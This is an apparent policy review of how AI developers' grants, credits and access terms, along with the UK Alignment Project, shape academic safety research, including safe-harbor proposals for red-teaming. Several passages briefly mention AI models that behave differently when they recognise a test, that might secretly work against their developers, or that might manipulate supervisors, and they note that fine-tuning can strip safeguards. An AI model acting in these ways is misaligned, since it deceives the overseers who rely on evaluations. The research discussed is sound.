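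Google's cash awards could support more of a project, including a student's time. In 2025 Google funded 56 projects led by 84 researchers in 12 countries. In one of several categories, AI for privacy, safety and security, it suggested studying how criminals use AI for scams, deepfakes and hacking, and how to improve safeguards such as watermarking and alignment. Google presented alignment partly as protection against attackers, while OpenAI's Superalignment team was more concerned with models that pursue the wrong aims themselves.

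### Microsoft's foundation model grants

Microsoft Research began its program, Accelerating Foundation Models Research (AFMR), with a small pilot in 2023. Evelyne Viegas, who directs its work with universities, told Microsoft that she had worried about academics' lack of access to models like ChatGPT. The company also linked the program to the voluntary AI commitments that the Biden administration had drafted.

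Microsoft opened a global call for proposals on August 24, 2023, and closed it 19 days later. It planned to notify winners on September 22, and they had until January 31 to spend up to $20,000 in Azure credits. With so little time, the program must have mostly helped researchers who already had a project in mind. But proposals only had to be one or two pages long, and Microsoft received close to 400 from 170 universities in 33 countries.

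Microsoft grouped its suggested topics under three aims: aligning AI with human goals, finding beneficial uses for it, and speeding up scientific discovery. The alignment topics covered how to evaluate models, reduce bias and misinformation, and keep answers faithful to evidence. These are safety questions in a broad sense, mostly about everyday products.

Microsoft's credits covered more models than those from OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers could prompt GPT-4, fine-tune models in the GPT-3 series, and use open models such as Meta's Llama 2. An interpretability group could probably have used Azure's machines to examine Llama 2's internal activations. Microsoft also offered Codex, five months after OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing the model.

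Microsoft's *How to apply* (2023) required a full-time faculty member to lead each project, so students and independent researchers could not apply on their own. The research had to be non-commercial and fit the approved uses of Microsoft's OpenAI service. Microsoft reviewed proposals internally and gave no feedback. It did not promise to keep proposals confidential, and applicants agreed that it could publicize their names and ideas, so a researcher with an original idea took some risk by applying, even if Microsoft rejected the proposal.

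Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Model Research (AFMR) program grew to 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, according to the company. If each project received the full $20,000, the credits were worth $4 million. Many projects applied AI to other subjects. A Korean team built an essay-writing tutor that 213 students used, and astronomers made a chatbot that draws on more than 300,000 papers. Mohan Zalake of the University of Illinois Chicago received support for a project on digital copies of doctors.

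An Oxford project was closer to alignment research. Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they wanted from language models, then had them talk to several models and rate the answers. They planned to use the ratings to train models that reflect a wider range of values. Developers usually collect such feedback from small and unrepresentative groups, so the project could improve the data used in RLHF.

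Microsoft's labels can make the amount of safety research look larger than it was. *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* lists ten projects, only one of them under "Responsible AI." That project may be valuable, but it uses AI models to study environmental justice for disaster recovery and city planning rather than researching AI safety.

AFMR has ended. Microsoft's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* describes a much smaller successor to AFMR, with 12 projects that each pair an academic with a Microsoft researcher. Judging by their titles, five are mainly about safety, with topics that include early warnings for agent failures and risks when several agents work together. Safety therefore seems to have a larger share than under AFMR, but Microsoft is also more closely involved in each project. The description doesn't include award sizes or a way to apply.

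Diyi Yang, the researcher Google featured, leads the Stanford project on groups of agents, so two companies have promoted the same academic's work on closely related problems. The companies seem more likely to have chosen a researcher already working on these problems than to have steered the research toward them, though one researcher is too few to establish a pattern.

The table compares the main programs on the six questions.

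| Question | Anthropic access program | Anthropic AI for Science | Anthropic Fellows | Gemini Academic Program | Microsoft AFMR (ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Anthropic, usually $1,000 in credits | Anthropic, up to $50,000 in credits | Anthropic, a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing | Google, no published amount | Microsoft, up to $20,000 in credits; some cash for minority-serving institutions |
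| Who names the topics? | Researchers, within Anthropic's safety priorities | Researchers, across the sciences | Mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose | Researchers; Google lists five interests | Researchers, within Microsoft's three aims |
| Who selects the winners? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
| Which models? | Standard Claude models | Claude, with limits for biology and chemistry | Mostly open models and public APIs | Gemini | OpenAI models on Azure and open models |
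| What conditions? | Usage policy, with no exemption | Usage policy, biosecurity check, publicity and interviews | Four months with a mentor; public output expected | Google may remove credits at its discretion | Faculty lead, non-commercial and approved uses, publicity |
| What research? | No published total | Hundreds of projects | Over 65 percent of fellows published | Examples include tests of agent robustness | 200 projects, many of them applications |

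## Access and legal protection that the programs leave out

Free credits make a model cheaper to use, but researchers who hold them must still obey the usage policy and can see only the model's inputs and outputs. Since 2023, academics have asked developers to protect them from suspension and lawsuits when they test a model in good faith. They have also asked for deeper access, because some of them need to see or change what happens inside the model.

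### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

In March 2024, 23 researchers, most of them at US universities, asked AI companies to adopt a safe harbor for this kind of testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public interest research. They kept most of the cases anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common or how justified the suspensions were. In the one case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarized existing pictures. The company gave no warning or explanation, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

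An academic group that loses model access over one risky experiment can lose the money in its account, and it can no longer use the model for its other projects.

Researchers also worried about two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies had used such laws against security researchers. The nearest AI example that Longpre and colleagues gave was a copyright case in which OpenAI alleged that the New York Times had hacked its model to gather evidence. Suspension was therefore a much more immediate risk than a lawsuit.

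These risks seem to have influenced what people studied. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers waited for others to go first, shared findings only with close contacts, or tested mild attacks instead of dangerous ones. Much of the research also focused on Meta's Llama 2, partly because people who run a model on their own machines have no account to lose. The risks would then have steered research even where no grant was involved. However, the evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that it left out anyone the risks had deterred altogether.

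The proposal asked companies for a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would not sue good-faith researchers under either law, and would waive any terms of service that conflicted with this promise. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize these researchers' accounts, and would hear appeals and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research because it went against the company's interests.

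In return for a company's promise of legal protection, researchers would protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the only judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith. Its promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

A company still has to tell researchers from attackers, and the proposal suggested that researchers register their plans in advance. Suppose a university group registers a study of 1,000 dangerous chemistry questions for May. If the company's monitoring flags the account that month, staff can check the requests against the plan and leave the account open if they match. An attacker without a registered plan wouldn't have this protection. Universities or a public body could vouch for researchers, or the company could decide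 who qualifies and let an independent reviewer hear appeals, perhaps within 30 days.

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024:

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave reasons when it blocked a request | Heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In part | No |
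| Anthropic | Security research only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed stress tests if researchers reported the harmful results | No | No | No |

Security research here means looking for conventional flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. A study of how often a model gives dangerous advice would usually not count as security research.

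### Why access programs were not enough

Longpre and colleagues objected that companies' existing programs for researchers let each company choose its own critics, because it could favor applicants who shared its values and reject others without explanation. They also reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application.

An impression of favoritism is weak evidence that it occurs, but some current rules make it possible. Anthropic, for instance, considers exemptions from its usage policy only for people who already work closely with its staff.

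AI companies did not turn against everyone who signed the proposal. Google and Microsoft have both since promoted the work of Diyi Yang of Stanford, who co-wrote it. But she had criticized the policies of a whole industry, and a company might react differently to someone who repeatedly embarrasses it over one of its products.

### The developers' case for control

Developers have good reasons to limit access, most obviously the risk of misuse. Attackers could use a public safe harbor to pass off their work as research, and deeper access could give them more ways to misuse a model. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and a company cannot recall weights once someone has copied them. Longpre and colleagues accepted that the balance between wider participation and misuse needed more empirical study.

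Privacy is another concern, since outsiders have extracted pieces of training data from commercial models. Anyone with the full training data could find far more personal information.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect rivals that collect a model's outputs in bulk to improve their own models. Detailed output probabilities probably make such copying easier, and a company that withholds them to prevent it also keeps them from academics.

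These arguments are stronger against handing over weights or training data than against a safe harbor, which need not reveal anything that a paying customer cannot already see. The risk of misuse is a good reason to check who a researcher is and what they plan to do, but not to let the company stop a study because the results might be embarrassing.

Technical controls can also reduce the risks of deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes letting researchers run their own analyses on a model's internals through the company's system without being able to copy the weights. It also suggests secure research sites and legal agreements. In 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, set up a taskforce of developers, evaluators and security experts on the risks of outside access. RUSI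 describes the taskforce in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

### Who has adopted a safe harbor

OpenAI was the first to respond. In late January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research." Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, but thought it was unclear which activities the protection covered. They emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no answer.

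Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, which argued that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the UK and US had mentioned outside access only in non-binding policies, and that the EU's AI Act did not set minimum conditions for it.

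A year after OpenAI's change, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The following month, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a broader proposal, with 34 authors, that combined legal safe harbors with a shared system for reporting flaws. *Position* (Longpre et al., 2025) pointed out that the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who reports it to one developer may leave the others exposed.

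In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does, and can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no company that had adopted it, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside testing.

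Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who take only the steps "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. This limit suits security flaws, which a researcher can often demonstrate once, but not safety studies that measure how often a model misbehaves, which may need thousands of attempts. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but wants to coordinate the timing. OpenAI's partial safe harbor therefore still appears to be the clearest response by a frontier developer, but it does not guarantee that researchers will keep their accounts.

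### What each level of access allows

Even a complete safe harbor would protect only the research that a model's interface allows. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and background information. The table applies these levels to a model that refuses a dangerous chemistry question.

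| Access | What the researcher can do | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Send prompts and read the answers | How often does the model refuse? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to produce other words | How close was it to answering? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Does it still have the dangerous knowledge? |
| Inspecting weights and activations | Record the model's internal values | What happens inside the model when it refuses? |
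| Modifying weights and activations | Disable or replace parts of the model | Which of those parts cause the refusal? |
| Training data and records | Examine what the model learned from, and how | Where did the knowledge come from, and what taught it to refuse? |

Casper and colleagues use "black-box access" for sampled text and "grey-box access" for partial information, such as output probabilities. White-box access includes the model's weights and activations and the freedom to fine-tune it. They put training data, source code and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box access", because someone can have all of a model's weights and still not know how its developer made it.

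Researchers who lack background information about a model can make serious mistakes. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behavior to RLHF, then learned after publication that the developer had not used RLHF on it. More experiments on the model's outputs might never have revealed the error.

According to Casper and colleagues, black-box tests have several limits:

- No one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a rare failure may never appear.
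- Researchers cannot study the parts of a system separately. A refusal might come from the model or from a filter that blocks the question first, and the two would need different fixes.
- A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

Black-box tests are still valuable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it shows how the system behaves. The same tests also work on very different kinds of models, and the access carries fewer risks. A university group can use black-box access to establish that a model gives dangerous advice, but may need more access to explain why or to rule out failures it has not seen.

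Both 2023–24 access studies describe an earlier generation of models, and some kinds of access have shrunk since. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Users of GPT-6 Astra get none, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Bucknall and Trager had recommended that developers offer trusted researchers both token probabilities and fine-tuning.

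*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats API access as the minimum for outside assessment, preferably with settings that evaluators can change, such as temperature. GPT-6 Astra lacks these adjustable settings. The paper found that access to models' internals and training data was still very limited and depended on what developers chose to allow. Experts have not agreed on what access researchers should get. In May, RUSI brought about 40 of them together to discuss the question, and its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* concluded that the field had no shared working definition of access.

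Black-box results are becoming harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that each step from a single model to a larger system or group of agents adds sources of variation (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Researchers testing several agents may then struggle to tell whether a bad result came from the model, the software around it or chance.

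### How access changes an interpretability project

Suppose a university group wants to know how language models track labels. The researchers tell a model that x is the doctor and y is the patient, then ask who needs treatment. With an open-weight model, they can record the activations as it processes each sentence, swap the activations for x with those for y, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they have evidence of where the model stores the labels.

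With a closed model, they can only ask more questions. A $1,000 credit award would buy thousands of answers but not a single activation.

In 2023, one researcher described a task of this kind to Bucknall and Trager. ChatGPT and GPT-4 handled it easily, but large open models struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth explaining how those models did something they could barely do. Open-weight models have since improved, so a group could probably use them to study this ability today. But the same problem recurs whenever a new ability or kind of misbehavior appears first in a closed model.

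For example, a research group may hear that a company's newest flagship model behaves better when it recognizes a test. If no open-weight model does this reliably, the group can study a weaker version of the behavior in an open-weight model and hope it works the same way. Or it can give up on studying the mechanism and use free credits to measure how often the flagship's behavior changes. The credits make the second option much cheaper. If the group chooses it, the developer has shifted the group's research from interpretability to evaluation without mentioning either in a call for proposals.

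Bucknall and Trager found some evidence that access affects research topics in this way. Seven of the 12 researchers they interviewed, all mainly academics, said that access could determine whether a project went ahead. One said that a lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations." They also examined 66 safety papers. None of the 25 on interpretability relied only on an API, compared with five of the 15 on evaluation. Academics wrote 18 of the 66 papers and used only open-source models in ten of those 18.

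The sample was small, and it came from papers by AI developers and research organizations and later work that cited them, so it probably overrepresents topics that interest companies. It also contains only finished papers. The interviews are better evidence of steering because they cover projects that the researchers never started.

### Restricted cyber models in 2026

In 2026 developers began to reserve their most capable cyber functions for selected testers. OpenAI, for example, limits its specialized cybersecurity models to defenders approved through Daybreak. An academic who uses credits to test a public model's hacking skills may mostly be measuring how well its safeguards work, and could not tell from a low score what an approved tester could do with fewer restrictions.

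It is unclear whether academics qualify for restricted access. A university's security team has networks to defend, so it might fit OpenAI's description. A doctoral student who wants to measure how much a model would help an attacker is not defending anything, although defenders could use the results. Anthropic's credits also exclude unreleased models.

Restrictions can also affect researchers who don't study cyberattacks. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that the gap between the models developers' employees can use and those outsiders can use may grow. If companies keep their best models for internal use, their own safety researchers will have better AI assistants than academics, even when both are working on the same problem with the same open-weight model.

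### Embedded evaluators and universities

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. That access could include much of what black-box researchers lack, such as training records and conversations with the people who built a model.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reported that Anthropic also admitted METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the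 four agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16.

| Developer | Evaluator | Terms and subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, through Faculty | Access similar to an employee's; Anthropic pays |
| Anthropic | METR | Six researchers with employee-level access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, on whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
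| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Interpretability researchers analyzing models' internals |

None of these evaluators is a university. Neither pledge is known to exclude academics, but the arrangements suit organizations that can assign full-time staff for weeks or months. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding, but few university groups could spare the money. Some of this new access has gone to organizations that developers had already helped to fund. Apollo had an AI Safety Fund grant, and Faculty appears to be the Faculty AI that won one in the same round.

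The evaluators' independence is also in question. A group of them published an open letter arguing that nobody should evaluate a company while doing other significant business with it. Accenture and Anthropic already have a joint business group. A professor with a research gift would have a weaker financial tie to the developer, but might still have to explain it.

OpenAI's version is much narrower than Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, its evaluators cannot use the company's internal Slack, can speak only to certain employees, and have not been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticized the terms. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed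 this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

The publication terms would be a particular problem for academics. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can say how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a doctoral student under the same terms could spend six weeks studying such a model and be unable to use the results in a thesis.

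Goodfire's agreement comes closest to what the interpretability group needs, because it lets Goodfire's researchers study the internals of OpenAI's models. But Goodfire is a company, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's staff. It plans to publish some of its findings, which academics could then try to reproduce on open-weight models.

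## Developer money in the UK's Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. AI developers contribute money and computing power, but AISI runs the fund and manages the selection. This should give developers less control than they have over the AI Safety Fund, which their own association now manages.

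### Who pays

The fund started with over £15 million. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and a new total of £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of that total.

| Type of partner | Partners |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes |
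| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business |
| Charities, research organizations and investors | Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy |

The announcement gave an amount for OpenAI but not for any other partner. The non-cash support includes up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits, according to the government's launch press release, and computing resources from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. If the £27 million includes all of Amazon's credits, OpenAI and Amazon together account for 39 percent of it.

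These sums are small for the companies. DIGIT called £27 million a rounding error next to spending on AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's contribution was less than 0.001% of that valuation.

### The research agenda

AISI wrote *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* itself, and said it had focused on areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates." It arranged the questions by academic discipline so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could start from a familiar field. Other disciplines included cryptography, computational complexity and learning theory (the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from a given amount of data). OpenAI's 2023 call named none of these fields, and the AI Safety Fund's rules excluded much of the theoretical work.

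One of the economics questions was how to use an AI model safely when its users know it is misaligned. Economists have models of persuasion in which a sender chooses what to reveal to manipulate a receiver. AISI asked whether the receiver could learn more by restricting the form of the message. For instance, a supervisor might refuse to read an AI's long argument for a plan and accept only answers to fixed questions. Researchers could use a mathematical model to work out when this would help and when the AI could still mislead the supervisor.

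The agenda also reflected AISI's own interests. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explained that some topics had more detail mainly because AISI staff or collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. AISI also suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) and the nonprofit Redwood Research. These lists were optional reading, but the developers' priorities could still reach applicants through them.

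### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI set out the procedure in two documents, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

1. Between July 30 and September 10, 2025, researchers submitted a short expression of interest that described the problem, their plan and a rough budget. AISI received over 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
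2. AISI checked eligibility, then had its research sponsors, the experts it assigns to projects, assess the proposals. They judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. AISI shortlisted 101.
3. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor for three or four weeks on a full proposal and budget.
4. A separate panel reviewed the full proposals. AISI kept the sponsors off this panel so that they could not favor projects they had helped to develop. Each partner could also score applications by its own criteria.
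5. A selection board made the funding decisions, and 60 projects won grants.

AISI funded under 8 percent of the applications, a higher share than in the Fast Grants but a lower one than in the AI Safety Fund. Most rejections came in the first stage, and about three in five shortlisted projects won funding. AISI had planned to announce the shortlist about a week after the deadline. With 800 applications, that would have meant assessing more than 100 a day, so the first reviews may have been brief.

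The third step gave AISI's staff a chance to change the research before anyone had funded it. If a sponsor suggests a different experiment, the applicant has a strong reason to agree, even though the sponsor will not vote on the proposal. So any steering of individual projects in this program probably came more from the government's researchers than from the companies.

AISI welcomed applicants who had never considered alignment before, but told them they were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful work in the field. The winners were less geographically spread than the applicants. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the 60 projects were in eight countries.

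### Whether OpenAI could influence selection

OpenAI said it was paying for more of the good projects that reviewers had already examined. It said its money did not create a new selection process, "nor influence the existing process."

OpenAI's money is very unlikely to have attracted applicants to a particular subject. OpenAI was not among the partners at launch, and full proposals were due four months before it announced its contribution, so applicants had already chosen their topics. If the £27 million was all for the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, and OpenAI's share would have paid for about 12 projects.

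However, the existing process already gave partners some influence, because they could apply their own criteria. AISI also told applicants that only certain funders would accept companies, and that projects it funded directly should be shorter than the rest. It apparently matched at least some projects with particular funders instead of pooling all the money. OpenAI could therefore have chosen its favorite dozen from the approved proposals and still truthfully said that it had not influenced the process. It is unclear whether OpenAI did this, because AISI's announcement did not show which partner paid for which project.

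Anthropic and Amazon had more opportunity to influence the first round, since they were partners before applications opened. It is also unclear whether either company scored any proposals. Even if they did, a project had to meet all of AISI's criteria before a partner could fund it. A company that disliked a good proposal could presumably decline to fund it, but the government or a charity could still support it.

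Developers also have ties to the project through its advisers. UK AISI lists expert advisers who "guide the direction and research focus," and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the advisory board leads the project. One adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, is on OpenAI's board. Another, Sydney Levine, whom AISI listed as unconfirmed, was a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants.

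AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the advisers may have had no part in individual awards. Kolter and Bengio are leading researchers whom a fund like this would want to consult anyway. But AISI could remove much of the doubt by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals closely followed its own team's plans, but in explaining its contribution to the Alignment Project, the company said it wanted outsiders to explore ideas that might not fit any company's plans and would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. It also argued that developers were best placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power. This division of labor suits a mathematician who needs neither, but it is less helpful to a university group that wants to examine a commercial model's internals.

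### Five of the funded projects

AISI described three winners in its announcement, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* described two more.

| Researchers | Field | What they plan to study |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Machine learning | An AI system called Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Economics | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems |
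| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Optimization | A way to make the results of training more predictable |
| Benjamin Van Roy (Stanford) | Mathematical modeling | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system |
| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy (Stanford) | Statistics | What data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences |

Four of the five projects are at universities, three of them at Stanford. These five are a poor guide to the other 55 projects, because AISI chose its examples to show variety and Stanford was publicizing its own staff. Still, none of the five mainly tests whether commercial models have dangerous abilities, which is the kind of work the AI Safety Fund was set up to support.

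The designer of an AI system can decide exactly what it remembers, which an employer cannot do with human employees. A company might, for example, make an agent forget its previous safety tests so that it cannot learn to recognize them, but this could also make the agent less useful to customers. The economists Bergemann and Morris will look for a systematic way to weigh safety against usefulness in such choices.

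Silverstein and Ganguli are working on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can perform well, and developers can't easily predict which set an ordinary optimizer will find. The Stanford method should reach different solutions with known probabilities, and the researchers will test whether this lets them steer training away from misaligned ones. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers could use the research to build more capable models as well as safer ones.

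### The government's grant agreement

The UK government attaches many more conditions to the money it gives universities than OpenAI attached to its Fast Grants. DSIT published a model agreement for the projects it funds, and AISI told applicants that the terms were typically not negotiable.

**Changes to the project.** Grantees may not change the research they agreed to do, but the government can change its scope or budget by giving reasonable written notice. It reviews each grant monthly and may then cut the funding, set new targets or end the project. If a group found in its second month that its method didn't work, it would need a signed amendment under DSIT's terms to try another, whereas with a gift from OpenAI it could probably switch straight away. Either side can also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, which makes it risky to hire someone for a year.

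Grantees do not have to submit papers for approval and can use the grant to pay for publication, but they must acknowledge the government's support. Confidential information is defined to include anything developed during the project, but grantees only have to protect information that belongs to DSIT, and they own their results. A more worrying clause allows the government to stop or reclaim a grant if one of the grantee's employees brings DSIT into disrepute. The clause is probably aimed at misconduct, though a researcher with embarrassing findings might not be sure of that.

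**Intellectual property.** Grantees own what they produce. The government gets a permanent, free, worldwide license to use it in support of other projects, and can pass this license on to others. The government could probably let a developer use a grantee's software without paying the university, if this supported another project.

In its answers to applicants' questions, AISI said they only had to declare any additional funding. The model agreement is stricter because it requires grantees to tell DSIT about outside contributions to the funded work and lets DSIT refuse them. The government could use this power to keep a developer from buying influence over a public project, but the rule may also delay harmless donations.

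DSIT reimburses grantees monthly for money they have spent, which is manageable for a large university but harder for a small nonprofit. The grants cover all eligible costs, and AISI lets institutions claim overhead equal to 20 percent of their labor costs without further paperwork. Doctoral students cannot lead a project unless the university employs them, and a grant cannot cover a full four-year doctorate.

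The signed agreements may differ from the model agreement. The published version still contains a comment in which a staff member asks whether the list of events that can lead to a grantee losing its funding needs changing.

The model also applies only to projects that DSIT funds. Other partners may use their own agreements. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder, and advised them to check with the funder before sharing results. A researcher whose grant comes from a developer might therefore need to ask that company, although Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's contribution and may handle such questions.

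The terms OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon use for the Alignment Project are unclear. Schmidt Sciences' own program on trustworthy AI shows one way they could differ from the government's. It funds long projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and decides whether to fund each further year based on progress. Under those terms, a grantee would have more freedom during each year than one DSIT reviews every month, but could still lose funding at the end of the year.

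### Plans for a second round

When AISI announced the first grants, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely that year, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

Many of the first projects will take some time to produce their main results. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, but up to two years for the program in general. A two-year project that started in March 2026 would finish in 2028.

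## Whether the programs changed what academics study

It is too early to judge what the Alignment Project's grants changed. OpenAI made its Superalignment Fast Grants in spring 2024, long enough ago to compare what some grantees studied before and after.

### The programs side by side

| Question | Superalignment Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund | API credits | Anthropic Fellows | Alignment Project |
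|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Four developers and four philanthropic donors | The company that offers the models | Anthropic | Public bodies, developers, charities and investors |
| Who names the topics? | OpenAI, though it welcomed others | The donors set the subject and the fund's manager wrote the calls | Researchers, within the company's interests | Mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose | AISI |
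| Who selects the winners? | OpenAI | Unclear for the second round | The company | Anthropic | AISI's reviewers and board, with possible scoring by partners |
| Which models? | Any the grantee can get | Deployed frontier models, with some room for biological tools | The company's public models, plus open ones at Microsoft | Mostly open models and public APIs | Any, and some projects need none |
| What conditions? | Short reports; publication expected | One-year limit; open results where safe | Usage policy and, usually, an expiry date | Four months with a mentor | For government grants, monthly reviews and a license to the results |
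| What research? | Includes weak-to-strong theory and interpretability | Mostly tests of dangerous capabilities | Hard to trace, since authors need not always mention credits | Studies of blackmail, subliminal learning and jailbreaks | Main results still to come |

Selection effects are almost certain in all five columns, because the funders chose whom to support and the grant programs rejected most applicants. It is harder to establish how much the funders also steered what researchers studied.

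A program can influence research topics most when researchers have to give up most of their own plans to take part. Anthropic's fellows work on an idea that a mentor pitched, so that program probably has the most influence over topics, although only for four months. The Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund could pay for a year of someone's time, which is enough reason to write a new proposal. A $1,000 credit award is too small for that, but it may determine which company's model a group tests. In the Alignment Project, AISI has most of the influence over topics.

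### Four grantees before and after

Four of the academic awards left enough of a public trail to follow.

TTIC's *Research Highlight* describes Zhiyuan Li as a deep learning theorist. He studies, among other things, how training settles on one solution out of many and why very large networks still do well on new data. In April 2024, he and Sanjeev Arora won a grant to study weak-to-strong generalization, a problem OpenAI had named four months earlier.

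Both are among the six authors of a paper on exactly that problem. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, replaced GPT-2 and GPT-4 with networks simple enough for proofs. Each computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

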